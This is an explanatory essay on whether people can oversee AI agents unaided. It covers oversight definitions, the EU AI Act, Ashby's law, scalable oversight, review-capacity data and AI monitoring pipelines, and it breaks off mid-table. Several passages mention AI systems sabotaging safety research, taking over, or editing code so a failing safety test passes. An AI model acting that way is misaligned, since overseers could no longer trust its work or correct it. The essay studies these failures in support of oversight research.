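# Can humans oversee and guide advanced AI without using AI?

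## What counts as overseeing AI without AI?

Human oversight of AI means finding out what an AI system does, judging whether that is acceptable, and correcting it when it isn't. A doctor does this when she checks a program's reading of a scan, and an engineer does it when he reviews what an AI model did on the company's computers overnight. AI systems now produce work faster than people can read it, sometimes on subjects that few people understand, and developers have begun to give part of the checking to other AI systems. People disagree about whether humans could manage without that help. The disagreement is hard to follow without first defining what counts as help from AI, because almost everyone who oversees a computer system uses some software to do it.

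Most of the systems at issue are language models. A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text until it can continue almost any text plausibly, and then trained further to follow instructions. What it has learned is stored in billions of numbers, not in rules written by hand. An AI agent is a language model with tools. Where a chatbot would give advice on fixing a broken program, an agent can edit the program, run it and try again after an error, perhaps for hours. The transcript of such a run records the agent's messages, its actions and, if the developer keeps it, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where an overseer can look: the chain of thought, the actions, the messages that agents send one another, and the internal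 activations, which are the numbers inside the model as it computes. A person can read the words and actions directly but needs instruments to interpret the activations.

### Oversight, control and guidance

Writers on AI policy often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, try to distinguish them by timing and level. In their account, control acts before or during operation, through measures such as a sandbox that keeps a program off the internet, a hard limit on what it may do, or a person who can shut it down. Oversight either concerns policy and governance or happens after the event, as when someone reviews past decisions, hears an appeal or writes up an accident.

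The line between oversight and control is not always clear. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its faults, happens well before operation, yet Manheim and Homewood class it as oversight. They also describe a factory line with a human inspector at the end. Managers can describe the same line as a machine plus an overseer or as one system with a human control built in. Their claim that oversight can prevent harm only where somebody also has control still holds up, since an alarm can't prevent harm if nobody can act on it.

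It is better to distinguish oversight, control and guidance by what each one does. Oversight is finding out what an AI system does and whether that is acceptable, with the means to correct it. Control is the power to direct, limit or stop the system, which requires oversight but goes beyond it. Guidance is broader than both and includes deciding, by law or otherwise, what AI people build, what they allow it to do and what they use it for. With a car, checking the speedometer is oversight, braking is control, and setting the speed limit is guidance.

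Other definitions draw the boundaries differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), on how far AI companies have automated their own research, counts informed control as part of oversight. It also defines the "oversight gap" as the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets. A company can have the people and tools for oversight and still leave a gap by skipping checks to save money or time. The question "Can humans oversee AI?" covers only capacity, so a yes would not establish that anyone actually does the oversight.

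### Monitoring, testing and forecasting

Monitoring means watching a system in use. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of staff following a patient's conversation with a mental-health chatbot, ready to step in if the patient mentions suicide. Monitoring can also be much slower. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how one person in a hospital may correct a single AI-written report while another follows the system's results over weeks to see whether they drift. Monitoring also includes investigating an incident afterwards, which draws on the same records.

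Testing means examining a system before use. A hospital considering a scan-reading program can run it on last year's scans, for which it already knows who was ill. Testers of language models also look for bad tendencies, such as deception, which is much harder than counting missed tumours.

Forecasting, or judging what is coming, helps people guide AI more than oversee it, because there is no system yet to watch or test. A school board setting exam rules for the next five years, for example, has to guess what chatbots will be able to do in that time. Governments and AI companies face the same problem with larger stakes.

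### How much help is still "a person"?

Gaube and colleagues work through a hospital in which an AI tool searches CT scans of the head for bleeding, the radiologist on duty decides what to do, and a senior radiologist audits the results. The auditor could have very different amounts of help:

1. A person alone. She pulls scans from the pile and reads them herself.
2. A person with ordinary software. A program logs every diagnosis and raises an alarm when the share of positive findings leaves its usual range.
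3. A person whom a model assists. A second AI model points out scans that look wrong and writes a note on each. She reads the note, looks at the scan and decides.
4. A model that judges while people check samples. The second model passes or fails every case, and she rereads fifty a week to see whether it does so properly.
5. Models alone. The second model overrules the first, and nobody looks.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists printed student answers that an AI model had graded, along with a sample solution, and asked them to check the grading. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The study was a workshop on designing better screens, so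 it didn't measure how many errors people catch, but it gives some idea of how hard it is to check an AI's work without AI help.

Ordinary software removes part of that burden while leaving the judgement to people. Manheim and Homewood mention the speedometer, which measures speed better than human senses do. A driver who checks one is still in control of the car.

A model that assists is closer to a model that judges than the list suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring tool that sets aside applicants whom an AI system evidently assessed fairly, so that the overseer has fewer cases to review. This helps the overseer, but it also means that only the tool judges whether those applicants were assessed fairly. If models work entirely alone, the result is no longer human oversight on the usual definitions. Sterz and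 colleagues require at least one natural person, as do Gaube and colleagues.

Policy documents use other terms for the human role. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes matching three arrangements to the level of risk: human-in-the-loop (a person takes part in each decision), human-on-the-loop (a person watches and can step in) and human-in-command (a person decides whether and how to use the system at all). These terms define the person's role but not whether she uses AI to carry it out. A person in the loop might read a chatbot's recommendation before approving each decision, while a person on the loop might use no AI and work from a printout.

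The checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) separates human control from AI oversight, and reserves AI-assisted oversight for when human capacity for meaningful oversight "reaches its limits". Someone then has to notice that the limit has been reached, which is hard for an overloaded reviewer. Research on scalable oversight starts from that limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Bowman and colleagues, who define the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at the task.

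### Where "without AI" ends

Oversight without AI, or unaided oversight, includes a person working alone and a person using ordinary software, but it is hard to define which software is ordinary. EU lawyers have worked on this harder than most because many duties in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, apply only to AI systems, including the duty of human oversight. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) to help people decide what counts as one, though in its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, it calls them non-binding and expects to revise them. The law firm CMS explains in *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* that the central test is whether a system infers how to produce its outputs, whereas traditional software follows rules.

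A keyword search clearly counts as oversight without AI. An overseer who searches ten thousand transcripts for "password" chose the word herself, and she knows the search will miss, for example, an agent that wrote "credentials". Privacy World's *The Reality of What an AI System Is* (2025) reports that spreadsheets, databases, hand-written scripts and simple forecasts from historical averages fall outside the EU definition of an AI system.

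Whether a spam filter counts as AI depends on how it works. A filter that blocks a list of addresses is a script, but one that has learned from millions of messages users marked as junk is machine learning, and CMS gives spam detection as an example. A company that uses a machine-learning filter to sort complaints before they reach its safety staff already has AI help in its oversight, though probably nobody there would describe it that way.

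It is harder to say whether a small trained classifier counts as AI. Suppose a researcher labels five hundred transcripts as fine or suspicious and fits a logistic regression to them. This is a formula that weighs a few features, such as the length of the run and the number of failed commands, and returns the probability that a transcript is suspicious. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the European Commission's guidelines exclude regression methods that only speed up a well-established optimisation, such as allocating bandwidth in a telephone network. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the EU AI Act covers logistic regression used to decide who gets public benefits. If both are right, whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act depends on what it is used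 for.

For oversight, the classifier is better counted as AI, because it has learned from examples which transcripts to flag as suspicious, and the overseer uses its flags to decide where to look. It is a very mild case, though, because she can print its few weights and work out by hand why it flagged a given transcript.

Someone who reads a chatbot's one-page summary of a four-hundred-page transcript and then makes up her own mind is clearly doing AI-assisted oversight, however careful she is, because she cannot weigh what the summary left out. People can also use AI without noticing, when a search page or log viewer puts a generated summary above the results.

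The legal definition of AI differs in places from the one needed here. An annex to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists expert systems, which apply knowledge written down by specialists, as a kind of AI alongside generative and agentic systems. But an overseer who can read every rule in such a program is in much the same position as one using a keyword search. A workable test is to count oversight as AI-assisted if a trained model determines, even in part, what the overseer sees or what she is told to think of it.

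### What an overseer needs

Having a human present is not enough for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

A human overseer needs causal power, which means that something she does must be able to change the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking may be enough. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no real option. She also needs epistemic access: she must know enough about her situation to see that a risk is coming and which action would avert it.

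Self-control means that an overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles, where so little happens that no normal person could stay attentive. Ditz and colleagues add coercion, since a threatened overseer is carrying out someone else's decisions. The last condition is fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who oversees an admissions system could have power, knowledge and self-control and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour. A milder example is a manager whose task is to hire the strongest candidates, who may be the wrong person to check the hiring software for unfairness.

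These definitions depend heavily on the words "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues say they left vague on purpose, because overseeing a reactor takes more knowledge than overseeing a toy. As a result, nobody can use the four conditions to prove in advance that an arrangement will work. The conditions are more useful for diagnosing whether oversight failed because the person couldn't act, didn't know enough, lacked self-control or didn't care.

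They also help show that AI assistance mainly offers epistemic access, and knowledge alone doesn't make someone an overseer. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The paper accepts that decision support can improve what overseers know, but recommends that designers also make sure overseers have a real chance to prevent the outcome.

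### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which the National Law Review says include AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that provide these systems to build them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should doubt it. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for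 police and border work.

Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions in a near-final version of this list. The fourth, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent because the law regulates what people do, not why they do it. Article 14 also does not require overseers to work unaided. It refers to "human-machine interface tools" and "interpretation tools", and does not rule out tools that are themselves AI models. Because it covers systems in use, it is of little help with forecasting.

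The article does not apply yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. One stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

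## Why do some argue that overseeing AI requires AI?

Article 14 lets an overseer use AI tools without obliging her to. Some researchers think she will soon have no choice. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The amount and difficulty of the AI work that needs checking exceed what people can check unaided.
2. Help from AI raises what people can check.
3. People can make that help reliable enough to depend on.
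4. Nobody will hold AI to a pace or scope that people can check alone.

So people need AI's help to keep control of AI.

The claim that people need AI to oversee AI depends on the premises about volume and pace. If AI produces work faster than unaided people can check it, and nobody slows it down, they will lose track of it whether or not AI help is any good. The premises about usefulness and reliability add only the hope that AI help will work. Someone who accepts the other premises but thinks AI help can never be reliable has to conclude that people need something they can't have, which gives her a strong reason to want AI slowed down.

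The argument concludes only that AI help is necessary, which is a much weaker claim than that it is enough. Surgeons need clean instruments, for example, but patients can still die when the instruments are clean. One failure of AI-assisted oversight therefore doesn't refute the argument. If people oversaw a large, fast AI operation well without AI, that would count against it.

### Which premise do critics deny?

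Critics who think people can oversee AI without using AI dispute the premise that AI produces too much work, and work too difficult, for people to check. They can point out that some output, such as a chatbot's packing list, doesn't need auditing, that people can read a sample instead of everything, and that ordinary software can do much of the sorting. The premise also combines two problems with different remedies. A survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), distinguishes the cost of having people evaluate AI frequently from the complexity that makes some work hard to evaluate. A company can hire more reviewers to handle volume, up to a point, but more reviewers help little if none of them can follow a proof. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* predicts that volume will overwhelm people long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

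Other critics doubt that AI makes oversight any easier. The same paper quotes Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who argue that current ways of building and deploying AI agents contribute to degrading human oversight. They are discussing agents in general, so their argument counts against the premise that AI is useful for oversight only if tools built for checking also degrade their users' oversight.

People who distrust AI overseers dispute the premise that such overseers are reliable. They get some support from *Comprehension Audits*, which reports no documented case of a leading AI company using the formal protocols of scalable oversight research in production. But companies already use AI for oversight without those protocols. The paper also cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying that automatic reviews check much of what the company's agents produce and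 that people step in only in exceptional cases.

Advocates of slower AI, and some people who refuse to use AI, deny the remaining premise, which is about pace. *Comprehension Audits* proposes one way to make it false. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without AI assistance, and work they couldn't explain would stop until they could. The research would then move only as fast as people could understand it. The premise is a prediction that companies and governments won't accept limits like this, so they could make it false by accepting them.

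### Wiener's warning about speed

The worry about speed is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine must stay under its maker's control because it can only produce what its maker put in. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned from the record of their past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

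Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he worried about how long it would take. If a machine finishes its task before its operators understand what it is doing, their criticism comes too late to change anything. He compared such operators to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react.

Being able to stop a machine isn't enough, because its operator also has to know when to stop it. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles can't stand up because he gets no signals about their position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner is in danger because he gets the information too late, even though the factory isn't especially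 fast. A company whose staff read an AI agent's transcripts a month late would be in a similar position.

Wiener wanted human understanding to develop in step with the machines' performance. He also thought that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. His article therefore supports the premise that AI can outpace unaided people, but it recommends getting the purpose right beforehand rather than having machines watch other machines.

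### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The closest thing the argument has to a theorem also comes from cybernetics. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby asked how much a regulator, meaning anything that acts to keep a result steady, can achieve with a limited set of responses. He called the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and explained his law of requisite variety with a game.

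| Disturber's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The disturber picks a row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. If the regulator wants *a*, it can always get it by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it loses column γ, it can't get *a* when the disturber plays 3, so over many games there will be at least two different outcomes. With α alone, the disturber decides which of the three outcomes occurs.

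The general result holds for any table in which no column contains the same outcome twice. To get the same outcome on a new row, the regulator has to switch to a column it hasn't yet used for that outcome. One outcome can therefore cover at most as many rows as there are columns. The number of different outcomes is then at least the number of the disturber's moves divided by the number of the regulator's. Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

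V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturber) − V(regulator)

If the disturber's variety is fixed, only more variety in the regulator can push that minimum down.

In oversight, the rows are things an AI system might do, the columns are the overseer's possible responses, and the outcomes are what happens in the world. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, applies the law this way. It also cites practitioners who find that human review fails at the speed and scale of agents, and who want machines to handle the variety while people set the limits and take responsibility for the results.

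Ashby also stated the law in terms of communication, saying that a regulator can do no better than the channel that gives it information. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten signallers inform the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is ten million, so the general can keep up with less than 6 per cent of what the enemy might do. The calculation would be similar if the divisions were AI agents and the signallers were people reading their transcripts.

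But generals do win battles against armies they can't follow in every detail, which suggests where the law's limits lie. The exercise is about complete regulation, which an overseer seldom needs. She needs to keep the outcome within an acceptable range, which may include many outcomes.

A more important condition in Ashby's basic version is that no column of the table repeats an outcome, so each disturbance calls for a different response. Oversight doesn't usually meet this condition. For example, cutting an agent's network access has much the same effect whether the agent was about to leak a password, send spam or attack a hospital. Ashby allowed for such repeats. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls by a further log *k*. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* says that a popular version of the law, in which a controller must always have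 at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, leaves out this kind of buffering and is false in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

Some defences work without responding to each threat. Ashby contrasted the fencer, who has to watch his opponent and parry each thrust, with the tortoise, whose shell stops bites and blows of every kind. A sandbox that keeps an agent off the internet works like the shell. It blocks many harmful actions without anyone having to recognise them, and it needs no AI. But it also blocks useful actions, and companies increasingly want agents that can use the internet.

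Under Ashby's law, the regulator's variety can also come from any source, including more staff, better rules and ordinary software. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do under its actual constraints, and applies Ashby's law to the latter. An overseer with a hundred possible responses but permission to use only two effectively has two. An AI checker adds useful variety only if its responses depend on what the overseen system is doing, and a checker that misses the dangerous cases adds none in those cases.

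Ashby pointed out that his law doesn't depend on experiment, because it is a fact about how people can arrange letters in a table. Whether overseeing AI resembles such a table is an empirical question. The law explains why a handful of reviewers with a few options can't precisely steer a system that does thousands of different things, but it doesn't show that they need AI to keep the system from doing harm.

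### Scalable oversight

Machine learning researchers encountered the problem when training AI systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists five research problems related to accidents, one of which is "scalable oversight". It uses the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside lost phones. The robot's designers could check its work by asking everyone in the office whether they had lost anything, but they can't do that after every sweep of the floor.

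The real aim in this example is something like a user who would be happy with the office after inspecting it for hours. Training takes far too many attempts for anyone to inspect the office that closely after each one, so designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal may learn to push the dirt under the rug.

Amodei and colleagues suggested giving a robot the true score on only a small share of its attempts, say a random 10 per cent, while still evaluating it on all of them. One way to do this is to train a model to predict the score a person would give and use its predictions for the other 90 per cent. This is already a simple form of AI-assisted oversight, since the model judges most of the work and learns from the few scores people supply.

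They also described an approach that doesn't need a model to stand in for the human judge. People can give general facts or rules about good results instead of judging each case. For example, someone might tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. A few minutes of human effort then covers many cases. It's hard to see how such rules would catch an unusual failure that nobody had thought to write a rule about.

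The same paper considers having a person approve risky actions before the robot takes them. It notes that this runs into the same difficulty, because the actions may come too fast for a person to judge, as Wiener worried, or there may be too many to approve.

Later work focused more on difficult tasks. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) looked for tasks that specialists can do but that both unaided non-specialists and the AI models of the time got wrong. They then let people work on the tasks by chatting with an unreliable model. These people did substantially better than the model alone and than they did unaided. This is direct evidence that AI help can improve people's performance even when the help is unreliable. However, the model only made mistakes, and the experiment didn't include a model that was trying to mislead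 anyone.

Researchers still disagree about whether scalable oversight is necessary. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls it a "foundational requirement" for trustworthy AI. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists the claim that it is necessary "by definition" among dubious intuitive arguments, and gives an equally intuitive counterargument that anomaly detectors, AI lie detectors and AI forecasting systems could replace it. Most of these are trained models, so even if they could replace scalable oversight, humans would still rely mostly on AI help.

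### Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has built the argument into a strategy for developing advanced AI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he notes that he works at the AI company Anthropic but speaks only for himself. The essay is part of a series on the alignment problem, which is roughly how to build powerful AI systems that don't pursue unintended aims.

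An earlier essay in the series, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, separates how hard the technical problem is from how well civilisation can respond to it. How well it can respond depends on three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop each new level of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the risk of a given kind of development. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

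"AI for AI safety" means using AI labour to strengthen all three. AI systems might do alignment research, test new models for dangerous behaviour, or help a government verify that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith says his approach to the problem emphasises this strategy, especially automated alignment research.

The case for the strategy rests on two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI helps people build still more capable AI. In the safety loop, people strengthen the three factors using AI systems that they can already use safely. This lets them safely use more capable systems to strengthen the factors further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. If AI labour went only into capabilities, people working on safety without AI would have to keep up with a process that kept getting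 faster.

The strategy doesn't assume that slowing AI is hopeless, since restraint is one of the three factors, and AI help may even make slowing it easier. But one careful developer's restraint isn't enough, because a less careful rival may press ahead, and the fear of that pushes both to take more risks.

The strategy works best while AI systems are capable enough to strengthen the security factors a great deal, but not yet capable enough to overpower humanity despite the safeguards around them. Restraint in AI development can make this period last longer. Once AI systems can overpower humanity, a failure of trust could be fatal.

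He considers several objections to his own proposal. People may be unable to tell good AI safety work from bad. AI systems with aims of their own may sabotage safety research while doing honest work on capabilities. Any system strong enough to help may also be strong enough to take over, in which case there is no period when AI can help but can't take over. He also considers practical objections. AI may become good at speeding up AI development before it becomes good at safety work, or companies may leave too little time for safety work or spend too little on it.

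He takes these objections seriously but doesn't think they defeat the strategy. The objection about evaluation is weaker for work that is easier to test. An engineer can test a program that searches logs by planting examples for it to find, but an argument that a new training method will remain safe in much more capable systems is harder to test before anyone relies on it. Whether the window exists depends on the order in which AI systems acquire particular skills, which nobody can predict with confidence.

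*The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, argues more bluntly that AI help is necessary. It says that if adequate safeguards exist by the time systems require ASL-5, an extremely strong safeguard standard, it will probably be only because AI has sped up safety research. It also warns that people would be unlikely to recover from major errors at that stage. If both claims are right, AI help with safety research has to be working before the most dangerous systems arrive.

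### Demand for oversight and capacity for it

AI can increase how much people are able to check, but it also increases how much they have to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes oversight demand from oversight capacity. Demand is how much oversight AI development needs, and capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, working hours and monitoring tools.

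Automating AI research moves both, and it can move each in either direction:

| | Makes oversight easier to achieve | Makes it harder to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Researchers have more time to review; AI agents leave detailed records; new AI tools help with checking | Companies employ fewer researchers; those who remain lose hands-on knowledge; results become harder to understand |
| Demand | More capable AI systems may make fewer mistakes than people | AI produces more work to review; it may make more mistakes than people; each decision may matter more |

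Suppose a team's work needs 100 hours of review a week and its staff have 100 hours for it. Automation then triples the work, so reviewing it would take 300 hours at the old rate. It also frees another 50 hours of staff time for review, which leaves the team 150 hours short. If an AI tool lets people check twice as much per hour without missing more, the shortfall disappears. If it lets them check only 50% more per hour, the team is still short by the equivalent of 75 hours at the old rate, even though the staff would truthfully say that AI had made reviewing easier.

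So AI help can be useful and still leave people further behind than they were before automation. The time it saves may also not go to review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that researchers could spend it making AI more capable, which would speed up progress and create more work to oversee.

The paper doesn't estimate which effect is stronger, but it proposes ways to find out, such as tracking how researchers divide their time and measuring how often AI-written work has defects under different levels of review. It also suggests directing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting to see how often the company's oversight catches the sabotage. This would directly test how reliable the oversight is, whereas a rise in the number of reviews could just mean that people were approving things faster.

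## How much AI activity can people watch unaided?

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic released that figure in September, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports it. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that agents made during the month. Nobody could read that many, but most probably don't need reading, because even opening a file or listing a folder's contents counts as a decision.

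### A staffing calculation

Suppose each of the 30,000 agents takes one consequential action an hour, such as deleting data or changing a program that other people rely on, and a person needs two minutes to review each action. Reviewing an hour's actions would take 1,000 hours, so 1,000 people would have to be reviewing at any moment. Agents work nights and weekends too. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes about 4.2 people. The company would need about 4,200 reviewers, before allowing for holidays or illness.

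That is expensive but not impossible. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions, though:

| Actions to review, per agent per hour | Minutes per review | Reviewers at any moment | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 100 | 420 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 4,200 |
| 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 21,000 |
| 45 | 2 | 45,000 | 189,000 |

The 45 in the last row comes from Anthropic's own numbers. A billion decisions shared among 30,000 agents over the 744 hours in August is about 45 per agent per hour, if those agents made all the decisions.

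Whether unaided review is feasible therefore depends mostly on how many actions count as consequential. An ordinary script can do some of the sorting by picking out every command that deletes, sends or publishes something. It will miss harmful commands that look harmless, such as an edit that makes a failing safety test pass. Two minutes may also be too little for a reviewer who hasn't followed the agent's work and has to learn what it was trying to do.

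Waiting for approval also slows an agent down. An agent that makes 45 decisions an hour takes 80 seconds over each. If it then waited two minutes for a person every time, it would make only 18 an hour, even if a reviewer were always free. If it waited only once an hour, it would lose about 3 per cent of its time. People can therefore approve a few important actions without slowing the agent much, but having them approve everything removes much of the reason for using agents.

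### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through a rapid increase in AI-written code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, which he chose to measure in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that colleagues can read and comment on before it is accepted, or merged.

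The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. More people were also writing code, so the company's total grew by a factor of 3.1. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI. The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

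The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total was growing so fast, the percentages hide some of what happened. Applying them to the growth in volume gives roughly this picture for every 100 pull requests the company had at the start:

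| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed far more code than before and still fell behind. Most of their extra reviews were approvals without comment. He et al. found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silently approving twice as many. A full-time reviewer could comment on well over three a month, so the company hadn't reached a limit of human ability. Its engineers had other work, and it didn't hire or free enough reviewers to keep up.

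The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier merged change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, who say they can't rule out slower damage. A change that opens a security hole or makes the program harder to maintain may cause no trouble for months. So someone who doubts that AI produces too much to check can't conclude from this result alone that much of the old human review was unnecessary.

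This was one company with unlimited AI tools and a public target, and the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. Its experience is evidence that human review falls behind when managers raise output without raising review capacity. It doesn't show that they had to do so, since they could have accepted fewer pull requests. The Decoder reports that human code review has also become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

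### How closely people watch

Even a company with enough reviewers would depend on their attention. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put a good deal of effort into oversight before an agent started, restricting what it could delete, drawing up plans with it and breaking large tasks into pieces small enough to test. They also checked its code afterwards. But they rarely watched it work, and most read its reasoning only when something prompted them to. A few relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

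Some developers checked finished code very thoroughly. "I read every single line," said one whose work fed into a larger system. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Several complained that they had to reread everything after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program. To save time, some treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, or took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

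Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could skip live monitoring because they gave agents small, quick tasks. But the researchers held the interviews in July and August 2025, and agents can now do much longer tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a measurement by METR, which tests AI systems on long tasks, that put one 2026 model's limit at tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. A developer who only glances at the result of a task that long checks much less of the work than with a small task.

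Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has by default asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Earlier in 2026, users were approving 93 per cent of these requests, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the figure at 97 per cent by August.

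If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9 per cent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better measure is how often people stop dangerous commands. The website Hyrax reports a test of this by Anthropic, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent) and an AI classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89 per cent). People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

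On these numbers, having a person review the commands the classifier allows would add little. The classifier missed 116 commands. If people caught 13.6 per cent of those too, they would stop 16 and let 100 through. They would stop fewer if the commands that fool the classifier also tend to fool people.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since teams that let the classifier decide produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. The test also put people in poor conditions for oversight, because they had to answer one small question after another about work they wanted to finish. Hyrax reports that when Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. They may often want a different design rather than see a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans. People may therefore oversee agents much better when given a few substantial decisions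 instead of hundreds of trivial ones.

### How AI monitoring divides the work

An AI monitor lets people look at a small part of what agents do without choosing that part blindly. The work usually goes like this:

1. Ordinary software records each agent's run.
2. A model reads all the records and flags those that look suspicious.
3. A slower and more expensive model may examine the flagged records and discard some of them.
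4. People read what remains, decide whether something is wrong and act on it.

In online monitoring, the monitoring model checks an action before it goes ahead and can block it. Offline monitoring reviews the record afterwards, so it can cover a whole run at once but can't prevent actions that have already happened.

Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful. The monitor detects 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

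| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
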